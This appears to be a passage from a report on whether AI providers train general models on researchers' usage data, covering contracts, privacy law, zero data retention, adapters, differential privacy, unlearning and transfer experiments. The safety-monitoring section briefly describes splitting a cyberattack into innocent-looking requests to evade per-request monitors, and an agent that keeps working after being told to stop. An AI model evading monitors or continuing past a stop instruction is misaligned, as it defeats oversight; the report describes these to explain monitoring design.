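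Neither company has published those protections. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the financial terms are also undisclosed. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, but nothing confirms them. It's therefore impossible to tell whether OpenAI found a technical way to keep its outputs out of Grok's training data or decided that the business was worth the risk.

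The change-of-control clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. OpenAI could threaten to leave within two weeks of the sale, and three months later it had a better contract. The editor's users had no such clause. Those who had left Privacy Mode off could switch it on or stop using the editor, but neither step would by itself retrieve the data Cursor had already collected. The announced protections concern OpenAI's models and outputs, and there is no sign that they cover what users typed.

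Constantin reports that OpenAI's existing models stayed available in the editor throughout the notice period. If the supply had then ended, programmers could have kept using the models there with their own API keys. A programmer who does this has a direct contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI's default of not training on customers' data applies to her. But her prompts still pass through an editor that SpaceX owns, and using her own key doesn't change the editor's terms.

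A university could ask for what OpenAI had. Its contract for a research tool could require notice of a sale, the right to cancel, and deletion of its researchers' logs before the new owner gets access to them. The affiliate clause also matters. Terms like GitHub's extend the licence to train to all of the company's affiliates, so a sale can give a model developer that licence without any change to the contract.

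### What the law adds

The law gives individuals some rights over data that identifies them, but it covers confidential scientific information much less. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" for training on data from the European Economic Area and the UK. This basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a genuine reason to do so and people's rights and interests don't outweigh that reason. Users can object, and GitHub lists that right in its announcement.

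PostHog faced the same European rules and excluded customers on its EU servers by default. It doesn't give its reason, but the contrast with GitHub shows that the rules let companies choose different defaults.

Data protection law also covers only data that can be linked to an identifiable person. If a developer removes the biologist's name and everything else that could identify her, the regulation no longer covers the remaining data, which may include her unpublished hypothesis, the part that is sensitive to her. To protect it, she would have to rely on the operator's contract, or perhaps on trade-secret law if her laboratory had taken steps to keep the idea secret.

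The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers. California's law, the broadest of the state laws according to King and colleagues, gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal information and to limit the use of sensitive information. It doesn't forbid companies to collect personal information.

#### The EU's training summary

Outsiders can seldom find out whether a developer used its customers' data. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that has applied to newly released models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, the provider has to state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other services, which it has to describe in general terms. If SpaceX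 trained a new Grok model on logs from its code editor and sold the model in Europe, the editor should therefore appear in the summary.

A truthful entry would show that a product's data went into a general model. At present, people usually learn this only when a company chooses to announce it. But a general description wouldn't show how many sessions came from scientists or what the model gained from them. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 2026, also requires high-level summaries, but King and colleagues expect little from it because it lacks enforcement.

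#### Changing the terms afterwards

US law is stricter when a company changes its promises about data it already holds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, established its position in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as an unfair practice, and the company settled. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow training could be unfair or deceptive.

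Anthropic and GitHub both announced their changes to training on user data in advance. Anthropic's change covered only new and resumed conversations, and GitHub's covered only data from the start date onward. A company that did the same with a research tool could begin training on its users' work next month without using any data it holds today.

The FTC has also taken the view that a company's privacy promises still apply after it is sold. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises still held, and that they would need users' affirmative consent before using already collected data in a materially different way. On that reasoning, SpaceX has to honour Privacy Mode for programmers who had it on, but those who had it off have less protection because Cursor had told them it might train on their data.

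A company that breaks such promises can lose the model as well as the data. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies delete the personal information they had used to train AI systems and the algorithms they had built with it. None of these companies developed large language models. Deleting a general model that took months and a great deal of money to train would be a far heavier penalty, and a regulator might hesitate to impose it over a small share of the training data.

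## Technical measures that keep usage data out of training

A regulator can punish a company for training on a biologist's draft only after finding out, when the model has already been trained on it. Technical measures can work before or during training. Some keep the draft from reaching the provider or the training program, and others limit what a model can learn from it.

### Running the model in the laboratory

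A laboratory can download an open model such as Kimi K2.5 and run it on its own servers, so the model's developer never receives a biologist's question. This works only if the research tool she uses calls the local model. Claude Science, for example, still sends part of her work to Anthropic.

Some data can leave the laboratory even with technical measures in place. A literature search sends a researcher's query to an outside search engine, and the software may send crash reports to its maker. The laboratory can check this without trusting either company by having its network administrator block outgoing connections and see what stops working.

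The main obstacle to running a model on one's own hardware is cost. At one byte each, Kimi's 1.04 trillion weights take up about 1,040 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller open models need far less memory but usually make more mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their strongest models.

### Zero data retention

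A laboratory that uses a model hosted by another company has to send text to machines it doesn't control. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. For customers it has approved for zero data retention, it leaves them out of those logs and keeps no copy after processing the request, so it can't add the text to a training set later. But this arrangement restricts only storage, not what OpenAI computes while the text is in memory, so the customer also depends on OpenAI's separate promise not to train on it.

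Some features can't work without storage, so uploaded files, saved conversations and searchable document collections may stay on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes them, even when the customer has zero data retention. If the biologist's literature tool stores her PDFs in such a collection, zero data retention doesn't cover them. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

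The operator may have its own copy of everything. Microsoft Learn's *enable zero data retention*, a forum answer about OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, warns that zero data retention doesn't affect an application's own logs, traces, chat history or stored files. An operator could therefore truthfully advertise that its model provider retains nothing while keeping all of the biologist's sessions itself.

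OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers have flagged, and its staff may read that content.

### Detecting misuse without keeping the text

Safety monitoring gives providers a reason to want logs even if they don't train on them. An OpenAI employee explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that a person planning a cyberattack can divide the work into requests that each look like ordinary research. A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't connect them. It also can't easily detect when an agent keeps working after the user told it to stop.

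Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially increased its data retention, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering eligible API customers zero data retention for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would let it do so.

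OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. In a second version, in development at the time, they would sit on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity and decides whether to act. The customer can look up the interactions in its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal.

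The text therefore still exists, but the customer keeps it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He says Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should hold the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and have the customer hold the case.

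This division protects the biologist's draft, but it could make a false alarm harder to resolve. If her questions about drug-tolerant bacteria triggered an alert, OpenAI would see a category such as biological risk, but not the context that shows her work is routine. Her institution would have to decide whether to reveal the draft to clear her.

The system blocks the text, which is the most valuable material for training, but OpenAI still receives the signals. Its announcement leaves unclear whether these count as customer data, which OpenAI has promised not to train on by default. A count of alerts by category could help OpenAI decide which kinds of misuse its next model should learn to refuse.

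The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans, so a scientist who pays for her own account isn't protected by it. Anthropic has moved towards a similar design with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reports that the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and that alerts go straight to the customer without an Anthropic employee reading anything. That system was in beta by late November.

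#### Checking the provider's machines

Encrypting stored data doesn't protect it while a model is using it. The provider's machine ordinarily has to decrypt a question before the model can answer it, and somebody who controls that machine could copy the decrypted text. On 25 November OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. It addresses this risk through confidential computing, in which the processor isolates the running program and its memory from the machine's administrators.

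The customer can check such a machine through remote attestation. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the customer's computer sends the question only if the signature is genuine and the customer accepts that version of the software. *OpenPcc* (2026) implements an open version of this on Intel and Nvidia hardware, with tamper-proof software logs that outsiders can verify. In a test with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights, it added less than 10% of the time the graphics processor took for a pass through the model to each request, so speed seems a minor obstacle, at least for a small model.

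Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is harmless. If the approved software copied every question into a training file, its signature would still be valid, so somebody has to inspect the code and each update. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such infrastructure, also lists trust boundaries, appeals and software updates among the challenges.

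### Labels that record permission

A provider that keeps sessions needs to know which ones it may train on. It can label each record with the account type, the user's training setting at the time and the date by which the record must be deleted. The training program then reads only from a store of permitted records, and engineers who build training sets have no access to the others.

When Anthropic selected conversations for outside researchers in 2026, it left out all team, enterprise and API customers and took Claude Code sessions only from individual users who had opted in to model improvement, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). OpenAI (2025) similarly says it takes human feedback for training only from users whose settings allow it.

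Labels fail most easily when a developer makes new data from old. Suppose the biologist's objection prompts another model to write a better answer, as in WildFeedback. The new answer comes from her session, even if it contains none of her words. Unless the program that generates it also copies the label from her session, the answer can enter training despite the restriction on her data.

Permission and anonymity also conflict. OpenAI separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before training on them, which protects the biologist if somebody steals the training set. But the company then can't easily find her conversations if she withdraws permission. An auditor would have the same difficulty tracing a sample of training records back to the users' settings, and would need access to the company's systems in any case.

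### Filters

Filters remove material from the remaining records. OpenAI's Privacy Filter model finds names, telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details and masks them before training. The model considers context, so it should leave a famous scientist's biography alone but mask a private person's contact details. In April 2026 OpenAI released a small version with open weights, which outsiders can run on their own text.

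A filter for personal data does little to keep unpublished research confidential, since a hypothesis needn't contain a name. An operator could also filter for confidential phrases or compare each record with a list of restricted documents, but somebody has to supply the list, and a paraphrase may get through.

Outsiders can test a released filter by planting invented personal details in sample texts and counting how many it misses. This test doesn't show that the provider applied the same filter, with the same settings, to its training data.

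### A separate adapter for each customer

A university may want the tool to learn from its scientists without sharing what it learns. The provider can leave the general model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for that university alone. The usual method is a low-rank adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

A language model consists largely of tables of weights, or matrices. A matrix *W* turns a list of numbers *x* into a new list *Wx*. The adapter adds a correction from two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*:

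$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If *x* contains 4,096 numbers, *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. With an adapter of rank 8, *A* compresses the 4,096 numbers to 8, and *B* expands those 8 back to 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapter.

The provider loads this adapter only for requests from the university. The biologist's correction about *E. coli* can then improve reports for her colleagues without affecting those for users outside the university. Deleting the adapter also removes everything it has learned, which is much harder to do with a general model.

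But the provider still needs the raw sessions to train the adapter, and a colleague in a rival group at the same university might extract something from them through the model. The provider could also easily undo the separation by adding *BA* to *W* permanently, or by training its general model on the adapted model's answers. If the model is open, the university can hold both files and confirm that the general one hasn't changed, but with a closed model it has to trust the provider.

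### Learning on the device

A tool can also train on the user's own computer, as in the nightly learning that Kongsilp simulated. If the updated weights stay there, neither the biologist's text nor anything the model learned from it reaches a general model.

In federated learning, each device sends its weight changes to a server, which averages them and updates a shared model. A researcher's draft stays on her laptop, but the weight changes computed from it go to the server and can reveal parts of the draft. Many models have a separate row of weights for every token, and a simple update from one short message changes only the rows for tokens in that message, so anyone who receives the update can tell which words she used. Cryptographic methods can hide individual updates from the server and reveal only their sum.

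Training on the user's device suits small models, such as one that ranks papers, because a laptop can't train a model with a trillion weights. The owner of the device can see how much data leaves it and when, but needs to inspect the software to know what the data contains.

### Differential privacy

A model trained on many people's sessions may still memorise one person's. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's records can change the result of training. It requires a training procedure *M* that includes some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in whether they contain the biologist's records, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

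$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, her records make no difference at all, so the model can't learn anything from them.

Epsilon is easier to interpret as a limit on detection. Suppose somebody who already knows all the other records thinks it equally likely that hers were or weren't in the training data, and then examines the finished model. With δ = 0, these are the limits on how sure that person can become:

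| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest certainty that her records were used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, so a model trained with ε = 8 may leak much less in practice, but the guarantee itself provides almost no protection.

Differentially private training computes how each person's records would change the model's weights and scales down any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together with enough random noise to obscure any one person's contribution. If 300 users object that reports generalise from one strain to all bacteria, the model can still learn from their objections. It probably can't learn from a correction made by one of the 50 people who study a rare parasite, although such corrections are among the most valuable in the logs.

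The unit of protection matters as much as ε. If the guarantee covers single messages at ε = 0.1 and the biologist has sent 100 of them, the guarantee for all her messages together weakens to ε = 10. The method also doesn't hide a secret that many people share. If 40 members of a laboratory discuss the same unpublished compound, a model could learn about it from the group even though each member's records have little effect on the model.

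Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights, shows how much the noise can reduce performance. It had a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but performed about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier. VaultGemma was pretrained from scratch, and adding a modest amount of private data to a finished model should reduce performance less. An outsider can't determine ε from a finished model. Planting unusual records in the training data and then looking for traces of them in the model can show that a claimed guarantee is false, but can't prove that it is true.

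### Removal after training

If the biologist's draft has already entered training, the only certain remedy is to retrain without it from the last checkpoint before it was used. For a general model, this could cost far more than anyone would spend on one user's request. Developers have therefore looked for other ways to remove the influence of particular records, an approach called machine unlearning. A simple version reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, while further training on other text protects the model's general abilities.

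The model may then stop producing the text without having lost the information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models treated with methods that also tried to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Storing the weights at a much lower precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The rounding had apparently erased the small changes that suppressed the knowledge.

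Removal also has to cover every model derived from the original. Grok 4.5 was trained on Cursor's data and then generated training examples for Grok 4.6, so deleting a session's influence from Grok 4.5 would leave whatever had passed to Grok 4.6.

### What a provider can learn without the text

These measures all apply to a customer's records, but a provider can also improve a model using what it knows about its customers' work. A provider that trains on no customer text and only counts complaints by type can still hire experts to write questions about the most common errors, or use a model to generate thousands of synthetic questions. If it then trained a general model on those questions, the biologist's objection would have influenced what the model learned, even though none of her words were in the training data.

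Providers' terms often allow them to collect usage metadata. OpenAI's API documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes analytics and usage statistics without customer content. According to the documentation, OpenAI collects system data to manage and operate its services, and its limits on where it may store custom

 content don't apply to this data.

A 2026 pilot at Anthropic showed that a company can learn from usage data without anyone reading the conversations. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. They wrote questions, such as what kind of task the user was working on, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers and dropped any group with too few users or conversations. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's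 servers, and the researchers received only a description of each group and its size.

The analysis was separate from training, since it produced only statistics and the researchers had no model to update. But Anthropic did not promise to keep the findings out of model development, and the opted-in Claude Code sessions in the sample could still go into training in the usual way. Stanford's group found that people often ran into friction with Claude, partly because it misunderstood their requests. A developer could write practice tasks based on that kind of finding. Anthropic published the aggregate data, so its competitors could do the same.

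Counts made this way are less reliable than the conversations behind them. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups, and nobody could check by reading the conversations. A developer who built training tasks from such counts might fix a problem that users seldom have.

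Broad statistics over thousands of users are probably harmless to a laboratory that wants to keep an unpublished result secret. But if the laboratory objects to helping general models improve, zero data retention and a ban on training with its text don't fully meet the objection, because its usage can still contribute indirectly.

### What outsiders can verify

Certificates are the most common form of evidence. OpenAI lists a SOC 2 report and certification under three ISO standards, which cover information security, privacy and AI management. Both involve outside auditors examining a company's procedures and controls. OpenAI also lists a STAR Level One assessment, which a company completes itself. The audits can show that a company has a procedure for excluding opted-out users, but they don't normally establish that a particular model never trained on a particular laboratory's sessions.

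An audit of the data itself can provide more evidence on a narrower question, such as whether published statistics reveal who the users are. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, the results of its pilot and $1,000 in Claude credits, and asked them to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases. As a result, Anthropic plans to require more users per group. The test did not examine which conversations had been used to train Claude.

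A laboratory can plant a marker to test for itself whether its sessions were used in training. It invents 1,000 similar sentences that exist nowhere else, picks one at random and includes it in its sessions. When a new model comes out, the laboratory checks which of the sentences the model assigns the highest probability. If the model never trained on the marker, the marker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test requires access to the model's probabilities for chosen texts, which providers may not offer.

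Models learn too little from one planted sentence for it to show reliably whether they trained on a user's data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted markers in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a text the model trained on than to one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Medium-length markers that appeared 100 times were undetectable. Markers of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times reached an AUC of 0.75. Pasting the same sentence into 1,000 sessions is impractical for a researcher, and OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data.

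Membership inference looks for signs that a model has trained on an ordinary, unmarked record, such as an unusually high probability for the record's exact wording. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on models with up to 12 billion weights in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most did barely better than guessing, partly because these models are trained on each text only about once, among an enormous number of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and it requires training many comparison models, which no laboratory could afford to do for a frontier model. Both studies examined pretraining. Post-training uses smaller datasets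 and may repeat them, so it could leave clearer traces.

A weak test can still be useful for a large collection of records. Suppose it flags 10% of texts that a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. A flag on the biologist's one draft is very weak evidence that the model trained on it. But if her university tests 10,000 sessions, it should expect about 500 flags if the provider trained on none of them and 1,000 if it trained on all of them. The first figure would normally vary by only about 22 by chance, so the university could easily tell the two cases apart. To establish the 5% rate, it would need similar sessions that the provider had certainly never received. If the provider had trained only on synthetic questions modelled on the university's sessions, the test would probably not detect it.

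## Whether training on research usage improves general capabilities

A university that proved a provider had trained on its sessions still wouldn't know whether they had made the model any better. For research usage to improve a general model, four things have to be true:

1. The developer trains on the usage data.
2. The training makes the model better at research tasks.
3. The improvement carries over to other tasks.
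4. The developer would not have achieved the same gain without the data.

### What developers say

OpenAI says that users' content helps improve its models' "general capabilities and safety", and that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. Anthropic told its users in 2025 that sharing their data would help future Claude models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning". Scientists use all three skills, but Anthropic's claim covers other users' data too.

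Neither company has published the size of the effect, either overall or for research use. Both statements also appear on pages that explain why a user might allow training, where a company has reason to stress the benefits. They are good evidence that developers train on data from personal accounts, but weak evidence of how much a general model gains. Cursor's disclosure about Grok 4.5 also confirms that the data was used in training without showing what it added.

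### Training on a research tool's questions

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion weights to search for sources and write reports with citations. Some of the training questions came from real users of OpenScholar, a research tool that uses scientific papers to answer questions.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on only the OpenScholar questions for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. For each question, a program fetched relevant web pages and a language model wrote a rubric from them. Another model then graded the trained model's reports against the rubric.

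| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (reports on scientific literature) | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| DeepResearchBench (reports on general topics) | 39.4 | 39.3 |

The model improved a lot on the test closest to its training questions and hardly at all on the others. ScholarQA weights citations heavily, so the model may mainly have learned to cite better. Five hundred training steps may also have been too few. Shao and colleagues found that some scores rose only after longer training.

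Their full training run did produce broader gains. The model first imitated 16,000 trajectories written by GPT-5, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 questions from OpenScholar and Search Arena, plus 4,000 from another dataset. The reinforcement learning raised its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. An early checkpoint also improved on short factual questions, from an average of 58.0 to 61.3, although the reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers.

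Scientists' questions were only one ingredient of that run, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from them. The users contributed only questions. Language models wrote the example trajectories and the rubrics, and the training included no clicks, ratings or corrections. The tests all involved finding information, so they don't show whether the model got better at mathematics or programming.

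### When narrow training carries over

A biologist's objection that a paper tested only one strain of *E. coli* could teach a model that fact, and possibly also the habit of checking what a study covered before generalising from it. The fact would help very few users, but the habit would also be useful for interpreting a drug trial or an opinion poll. No published experiment has measured which of the two a model learns from scientists' corrections, though several have tested whether other kinds of narrow training carry over to other tasks.

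#### Mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on math problems. They trained some copies to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. The table shows the imitation run that used solutions with long reasoning.

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
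|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score, while imitation lowered several. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. They think reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning and disturbs the model's other abilities less than imitation does. In their experiment, it changed the model's word probabilities much less, and the words it affected on mathematics problems included logical ones such as "But" and "So". If they are right, how a developer trains on scientists'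 sessions could matter as much as what the sessions contain.

They summarise transfer in an index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

The gains from reinforcement learning did carry over to other reasoning tests, but much less than the reported index of about 80 suggests. Most of that figure comes from the planning test, where the model's score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the index falls to about 15.

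A very low starting score can also mean that the model knew the answer but didn't present it in the required form. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models practised finding counterexamples to mathematical statements, and their scores on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes part of the increase to format, because the original model mostly ignored the answer template and imitation taught it to follow one. The last 10 points are better evidence of transfer because they came after the model had learned the template.

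Other experiments give mixed results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though they did poorly at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found. Training on code helped an instruction-tuned model on most other tests, but it made a base model's answers so rigid in form that the scoring program sometimes couldn't find them. Some of the losses were therefore partly due to format.

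#### Everyday conversation

Research questions often have no single correct answer, so training on research usage is more like training on open-ended conversation than training on mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared conversation and mathematics in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts of one kind or the other, for the same number of steps. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the conversation answers. They also trained on a smaller set of about 1,000 conversation prompts.

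| Test | Before | Mathematics, 5,000 | Conversation, 5,000 | Conversation, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| GPQA | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 34.8 |

Training on conversation improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Better formatting explains little of this improvement, because format errors were rare from the start, while the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%.

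The science scores are less encouraging. Mathematics training left the GPQA score unchanged, whereas Huan and colleagues saw a gain of 15 points with a larger model. Training on 5,000 questions from many fields, mostly scientific and technical, lowered the score by 4.5 points to 38.9 when a verifier checked the answers. That drop could be chance, since the test has only 198 questions, but training on scientific questions clearly doesn't guarantee a higher science score.

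These results make it plausible that research usage could improve a general model, but they also suggest that other prompts could replace it. If 1,000 ordinary conversation prompts can produce most of the gain in mathematics and programming, a developer has little need for scientists' prompts in those areas. Quality on open-ended tasks, however, kept rising with more prompts. The experiment shows that one set of prompts can replace another, but its reward model had learned from human preferences, so it does not show that a developer can do without human judgement.

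All of these were small models, and most had had little or no post-training. A base model may have abilities that almost any reinforcement learning brings out, while a commercial general model has already had that training. If so, adding one more source of data would improve the commercial model much less. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results with real conversations, which were mostly small gains and one clear loss.

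#### Research planning and search

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the initial model graded new plans against the rubrics.

The model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning plans and by 17.5% on plans from eight quantitative fields, relative to its starting scores. On the second set, it did better than a model trained on papers from those fields. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes a research plan good in general. A model might learn something similar from the biologist's objection, but they measured transfer only from one field's plans to another's, not to other kinds of task.

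In direct comparisons of medical plans, the result also depended on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plans 69% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 29%. For machine learning, 25 human experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgements but found them less feasible and less clear about how to carry them out. Goel and colleagues say their training may only bring out planning ability the model already had, which would make it easier to get the same gain from other data.

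Training on research tasks can also harm a general model. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team trained a small version of its Hunyuan3 model only on search tasks. Search improved, but most general scores fell, particularly in mathematics, science and logic. Users of a general assistant would have noticed the decline, since they also ask it to write documents and solve problems.

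The team repaired the damage by mixing search training with general problems. It first trained four expert models, one each for mathematics, coding, logic and science. The search model then answered each general problem, and the matching expert calculated the probability of each token in the answer. As in SDPO, training raised or lowered each token's probability according to the difference between the two models' probabilities, with the expert in place of the user's message. The final model beat the original Hunyuan3 on a broad range of general tests, but much of its general training came from the experts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the search data.

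An agent that does well at one kind of research can do poorly at another. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 32.9 for Tongyi on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 26.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research. But on the literature reports in ScholarQA, Shao and colleagues measured 46.5 for Tongyi and 88.3 for their own, smaller model. Tongyi lost points partly because it doesn't produce citations.

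### How much scientific usage there is

ChatGPT received about 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in the hard sciences, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes Prism for AI-Fueled Scientific Research* (2026). Assuming ChatGPT's total traffic is about 18 billion messages a week, these messages make up about 0.05% of it. If the total were half as large, the share would still be below 0.1%.

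In a random sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages, about 47 would be scientific, too few to have much effect on training. But a developer could select only the scientific messages, much as Han and colleagues selected replies that had received hearts. ChatGPT receives 8.4 million scientific messages a week, or 100,000 every two hours.

Suppose half of these messages come from accounts that allow training on their data, and one in 200 of those contains an expert's correction. The developer would then receive 21,000 corrections a week, more than twice the number of questions used in DR Tulu's reinforcement learning. Some might expose errors that no annotator thought to look for. So even a small share of traffic can be a large training set, especially if it contains work that ordinary users never bring.

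Rare messages aren't necessarily valuable, though. A physicist may ask for help formatting a table, and a message about quantum mechanics may come from a student doing homework. Corrections that do come from experts are hard to check automatically, and many would teach the model a fact that matters to only a few laboratories. There may also be little left to gain after the first few thousand good examples. Shao and colleagues found that imitating 5% of their trajectories, or about 800, brought large improvements on long reports, and that the benefit mostly levelled off after half of them.

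### What the data adds beyond the alternatives

A developer without research logs wouldn't leave that part of its training empty. It would spend the time and money on something else. The marginal contribution of usage data is therefore

$$\text{marginal contribution} = Q(D + U) - Q(D + S)$$

where *Q* is the model's score on general tests, *D* is the rest of the training data, *U* is the usage data and *S* is the best substitute the developer could get for the same cost.

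In Jin and colleagues' experiment on chat data, a control model trained without the users' feedback achieved nearly the same gain on AlpacaEval as the model trained with it. The control still used real users' requests, so the experiment doesn't show how well invented requests would have worked.

A small additional gain can still bring progress forward. If a developer's models normally gain 12 points a year on some test and training on research logs adds one point, the developer reaches a given score about a month before an otherwise similar competitor without the logs.

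#### Synthetic problems

Language models can write large numbers of research tasks. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes a research agent that was trained first to imitate 14,000 synthetic trajectories and then to answer synthetic questions, with no usage logs in either stage.

Published papers are a good source of research-planning tasks. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns each paper into a question and a rubric. If both come from the same part of the paper, the question can give away the rubric's criteria, and a model can score well by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* therefore takes the question from the paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This reduced leakage of the criteria to 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets. Models trained on *PaperGym* data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while models trained on an existing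 scientific dataset won 28.2%.

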